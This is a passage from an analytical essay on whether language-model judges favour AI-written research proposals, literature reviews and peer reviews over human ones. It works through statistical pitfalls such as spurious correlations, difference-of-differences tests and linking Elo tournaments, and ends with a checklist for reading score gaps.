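Both model reviewers correctly identified whether a person or an AI wrote each of the 32 proposals. The human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human-written ones, and individual reviewers' accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. The models would probably do worse if they judged one proposal at a time, because seeing all 32 together makes eight unusual texts easier to spot.

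The model reviewers often recognised AI-written proposals by features the scoring guide asked for, so their high scores for these proposals do not establish that they rewarded AI text for being AI text. They said the signs were long lists of tools, round timelines and a standard step for handling risk. Under the guide, top marks go only to plans that name their data, software and computing needs precisely and that address risks. A judge who applied the guide literally would give such a plan high marks whoever wrote it. The human reviewers sometimes considered the same tools irrelevant and the same timelines unrealistic.

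Sonnet 4.6's results give some reason to doubt that recognition is the whole cause. It identified only 67% of the AI-written proposals but still scored them half a point higher overall than the human-written ones. A better test would be to compare its scores for the AI-written proposals it recognised with its scores for those it mistook for human work.

### Why a correlation of −0.95 says little here

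Across projects, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between the panel's score for the human-written plan and the AI-written plan's lead over it. The AI-written plans did best against weak human plans, such as one on gravitational waves that scored 2.4.

Much of this correlation is arithmetic, because the AI lead is the AI score minus the human score, so the human score appears on both axes. If every AI-written plan scores 3.5 and three human-written plans score 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the AI leads are 1, 0 and −1. The correlation between human score and AI lead is then exactly −1, even though the AI-written plans all score the same.

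More generally, if the AI and human scores are unrelated, the expected correlation is

$$r=-\frac{\sigma_H}{\sqrt{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_A^2}},$$

where $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_A$ are the standard deviations of the human and average AI scores across projects. The published figures give 0.59 for $\sigma_H$ and between about 0.27 and 0.47 for $\sigma_A$, depending on how closely the three AI scores on a project move together. The formula then predicts a correlation between −0.91 and −0.78. With eight projects, −0.95 isn't clearly different from that.

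The correlation shouldn't be used to explain the models' bias, although a thin human plan is still easy to beat. Liu and colleagues conclude that the bias is concentrated in a few projects, yet they also observe that the model reviewers' leads exceed the panel's by a nearly constant amount, which would mean the bias is spread fairly evenly across the projects. Plotting the AI scores directly against the human scores would have avoided the problem.

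### Proposals written with some help from AI

Outside experiments, proposals are often hard to classify as human-written or AI-written, because people write them with AI assistance. *Beyond Better Ideas*, by Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, is the study of student proposals in which GPT-4.1 matched the panel's scores better than the panel's rankings. It also compared 36 proposals from teams that had an AI assistant with 34 from teams that did not. The table gives averages over all six ratings.

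| Judge | AI-assisted | Unassisted | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.898 | 3.765 | 0.133 | 0.036 |
| Human panel | 3.605 | 3.605 | 0.000 | 0.997 |
| Difference of differences | | | 0.133 | 0.059 |

To show that GPT-4.1 has a bias that people lack, we need to test the difference between the two gaps, as in the last row. It isn't enough that the first gap is statistically significant and the second is not. The p-value for the difference is larger because the panel's gap is also uncertain. For the single rating of overall quality, the difference of differences is 0.138 (p = 0.279).

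These tests also treat the 70 proposals as independent, although each of the 35 teams submitted a draft and a revision. If each team's two versions were similar enough to count as one proposal, the p-value of 0.059 would rise to about 0.18. Another analysis entered the six ratings of each proposal separately and gave a p-value of 0.011, but ratings of the same proposal tend to be correlated, so six of them provide much less information than ratings of six separate proposals would.

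The bigger problem is that the two groups had only one of the 20 research questions in common. The difference of differences corrects for part of this. If the AI-assisted teams happened to get questions that led to better proposals, both judges would score those proposals higher and the difference in quality would cancel. But it doesn't correct for a judge's preference for certain topics, and GPT-4.1 may have favoured proposals on the AI-assisted teams' questions whether or not an assistant helped write them.

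The ratings for broad applicability make this a real possibility. GPT-4.1 rated the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher on that quality, while the panel rated them 0.16 points lower, the largest disagreement on any quality. How widely a proposal applies depends a great deal on the question it answers. On soundness, GPT-4.1 was slightly less favorable to the AI-assisted proposals than the panel was. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues treat the panel's comparison of the groups as an association, not an effect of AI assistance.

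Even a small difference between the two groups' scores can matter when a judge gives nearly every proposal the same score. GPT-4.1 gave an overall score of at least 4 to 94% of the AI-assisted proposals and 76% of the unassisted ones. A funder that required a score of at least 4 would reject 2 of the 36 AI-assisted proposals and 8 of the 34 unassisted ones.

The gap of 0.13 points is much smaller than the 0.9 in physics, as one would expect if the preference depends on how much of the text an AI wrote. But the studies used different judges, fields and scoring guides, so comparing them can't establish this. Mixed authorship also makes it impossible for a funder to correct the scores by subtracting an offset from the AI-written proposals if it doesn't know which they are or how much help the applicants had.

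### Literature reviews with the human drafts near the bottom

The widest disagreement between experts and a model judge comes from a related task, writing literature reviews. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 105 researchers compare anonymous drafts on topics in their own fields. People wrote some of the drafts, and nine AI systems wrote the rest. A language model, Qwen3-235B, then compared a sample of 500 pairs. The Elo ratings for overall usefulness average about 1000 for both the researchers' comparisons and the model's.

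| Writer | Experts | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 2490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1286 | 2096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 | 1068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1117 | 1370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
| Qwen3 235B | 836 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The experts ranked the human drafts first, while the model judge ranked them eighth of ten. When the experts picked a winner between a human and an AI draft, they chose the AI draft in 208 of 904 cases, or 23%.

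Without the human drafts, the two rankings of the nine AI systems differ only by two swaps between neighbours, and their Spearman correlation is 0.97. With the human drafts included, the correlation falls to 0.64. (Zhao and colleagues report 0.467, and the difference may come from the smaller sample of pairs.) As the offset model predicts, a judge can be very good at ranking AI systems against one another and still badly misplace human writers among them.

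The model judge's ratings shouldn't be taken literally, though. A gap of 2,180 points implies that a human draft would beat one from GPT-5.2 about once in 280,000 comparisons, and a sample of 500 is too small to establish that rate. Ratings spread this far apart when a judge almost always gives the same verdict. The judge did prefer human drafts to those of the two weakest systems, so its verdicts depended on more than whether an AI wrote the text.

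On overall usefulness, Qwen agreed with the experts on 61% of verdicts and with a second model judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, on about 75%. Adding the second judge would therefore not have exposed the problem.

Zhao and colleagues improved the judge by showing it earlier comparisons with the experts' verdicts, along with research gaps taken from human-written drafts. Its correlation with the experts' ranking rose from 0.467 to 0.792. With newer judges, the same material raised the correlation from 0.770 to 0.952 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.809 to 0.976 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

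Some of this gain may come from replacing one offset with another. Experts usually preferred the human drafts, so a judge could learn from the examples to favour whatever looks human-written. In the ratings above, moving the human drafts to first place would raise the correlation from 0.64 to 0.98 without improving how the judge compares AI drafts. Testing the improved judge only on pairs of AI drafts would show whether it had learned anything more.

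### Peer reviews in which people also preferred the AI's text

Human readers sometimes prefer AI-written text too, so a model's preference for it isn't necessarily a bias. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared human and AI reviews of 124 unpublished papers. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts, and 88% of authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a review of each paper. GPT-5.5 then compared the two reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

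GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in 132 of 134 pairs and never chose the human one, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs without knowing that an AI had written one of the reviews, and they picked the AI review 26 times out of 30. GPT-5.5's verdicts were more one-sided than the editors', but a judge can produce that result by being consistent, without a bias toward AI writing.

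King and Worthington also tested two common explanations for a bias, writing style and length. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage when the human reviews were rewritten in the AI's style and when reviews of similar length were compared. A separate check of claims against the manuscripts, which depends much less on taste in writing, found error rates of 5% for the AI reviews (57 in 1,039) and 16% for the human ones (152 in 956), according to EconoTimes.

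The editors' judgements are the weakest part of the evidence. The editors had not read the manuscripts, and Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that they couldn't judge a review's scientific depth without a close reading. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that they may not have been experts in the papers' subjects and that a language model produced the qualities the judge used to compare the reviews. Editors who see only the reviews may reward the same thoroughness that GPT-5.5 rewards. The two judges could then share an offset, which would make the difference of differences small even though both were wrong.

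Readers who know the papers well have given mixed verdicts on AI reviews. Li cites one study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything but clarity and politeness. In another study, authors surveyed at a large AI conference preferred the AI reviews in more categories but complained of nitpicking and weak judgement of the big picture. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours checking 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. The editors' preference may well have been partly right.

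The peer reviews show that a panel's verdict has to be checked before anyone uses it to call a model biased. They don't show that the AI-written physics proposals deserved their extra 0.9 points, because reviewing a paper differs from planning a study. A reviewer can check each criticism against a finished manuscript, but much of a proposal's merit depends on events that haven't happened.

### Telling a bias from a difference the panel missed

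Three accounts fit the physics results equally well:

| Account | Real AI lead | Panel's offset | Models' offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models are biased | 0 | 0 | +0.9 |
| The panel missed a real difference | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Some of each | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.5 |

In every row, the panel's scores show no gap between human-written and AI-written proposals, while the models' scores show a gap of 0.9. Thelwall and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their study of grant applications, where they treated the reviewers' average score as correct although nobody can know how well reviewers choose.

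The physics panel could have had an offset. Its members had to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each proposal before scoring it, and they guessed correctly about three-quarters of the time, so a reviewer who distrusts AI could have marked down the proposals that looked AI-written. The existing scores allow a partial check, because the reviewers mistook AI-written proposals for human work about 20 times. If suspicion lowers scores, the same proposal should score lower with reviewers who thought it was AI-written than with those who thought it was human-written. But a reviewer might guess "AI" because a plan is poor, so a better test would attach false labels at random.

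Matching the topics of human-written and AI-written proposals, as the physics study did, keeps a judge's preference for certain subjects from skewing the comparison. The same human panel also needs to score both sets. If separate panels score them, a difference in strictness between the panels cannot be distinguished from a difference in quality between the proposals.

Rewriting helps to locate an offset. Liu and colleagues only corrected grammar, which leaves most of a writer's style in place. Suppose a team has a language model rewrite both populations in one style, and a model judge gives these average scores:

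| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Human-written | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The AI lead falls from 0.9 to 0.2, so about 0.7 points came from the wording. The remaining 0.2 could reflect quality or a preference for the kind of content AI writers choose. Someone has to check that the rewriting didn't also fix problems in the science, and the human panel should score both versions. If the panel's scores for the human-written plans also rise by 0.7, the rewritten plans may simply be easier to follow, which would be a real improvement.

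Outcomes are the only evidence that doesn't depend on how human or model judges read a proposal. In Si and colleagues' execution study, experts who read only the proposals favoured the AI ideas by 1.35 points more overall than experts who later reviewed the finished papers. A human panel can therefore have a larger offset than the models' offset of 0.9 in physics, and this panel's offset favoured AI.

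### Linking two tournaments

Elo ratings make comparisons between populations even easier to misread. Suppose one tournament ranks human-written proposals and its winner is rated 1650, while another ranks AI-written proposals and its winner is rated 1700. Each tournament has its own arbitrary zero point, so these ratings cannot be used to tell which winner is better.

To connect the two scales, some proposals have to take part in both tournaments. Suppose three human-written proposals also enter the AI tournament:

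| Proposal | Human tournament | AI tournament | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1600 | 1480 | −120 |
| Y | 1500 | 1390 | −110 |
| Z | 1400 | 1270 | −130 |

The average shift is −120, so adding 120 points to all ratings in the AI tournament converts them to the human scale. The AI winner's rating rises from 1700 to 1820, well above the human winner's 1650. The shifts are also similar, so a single offset converts between the scales quite well.

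LitReview Arena shows what happens when they don't agree. Besides the main tournament, Zhao and colleagues ran a smaller one that included two programs built for writing literature reviews. The human drafts were rated 1669 in the main tournament and 1912 in the smaller one, although nobody had improved them. (In a third tournament, on biology topics, human drafts were rated 2267.) The better of the two programs, Open Deep Research, scored 1833 in the smaller tournament, and a reader might want to know how that compares with GPT-5.2's 1449 in the main one. Three entries appear in both, assuming that the two averages cover the same systems each time:

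| Common entry | Main | Smaller | Shift | Open Deep Research on the main scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drafts | 1669 | 1912 | +243 | 1589 |
| Average of agent systems | 1182 | 1512 | +330 | 1503 |
| Average of plain language models | 721 | 1248 | +527 | 1305 |

Open Deep Research ranks above GPT-5.2 with two of the links and below it with the third. The shifts differ by almost 300 points because the same entries' scores span a narrower range in the smaller tournament, so no single shift can align the two scales. Using only the human drafts as the link would have given a clear answer with no sign of a problem.

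Common entries put the ratings on one scale but don't remove the judge's bias toward AI-written text. In the first example, the human-written proposals X, Y and Z competed against AI-written ones. If the bias is worth 100 Elo points, it lowers all three ratings by about 100 in the AI tournament. The true shift is then only −20, and the AI winner should be rated 1720 instead of 1820. The consistency check can't detect this error because the shifts for X, Y and Z would still agree with one another.

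Under the offset model, it makes sense to have the model judge rank human-written and AI-written proposals separately, since its offset cancels within each group, and to have human experts judge pairs with one proposal from each group. With 200 evenly matched pairs, the experts' verdicts would estimate the gap between the groups to within about 50 Elo points. That estimate would still include the experts' own offset, but they would need to give far fewer verdicts than if they ranked every proposal.

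### A checklist for reading a score gap

1. Check that the same judges scored both populations and that a human panel scored the same texts.
2. Check that the two populations answered the same questions.
3. Look for a test of the difference of differences, not one p-value for the model and another for the panel.
4. Compare the gaps quality by quality, and watch for scores stuck at the top of the scale.
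5. Ask how often the panel could tell who wrote a proposal, and whether its scores follow its guesses.
6. See whether the gap survives when both populations are rewritten in one style.
7. If the ratings come from separate tournaments, look for several common entries whose shifts agree, and find out who judged the pairs that cross between populations.
8. Treat the gap as a disagreement between judges until someone has carried out proposals from both populations.
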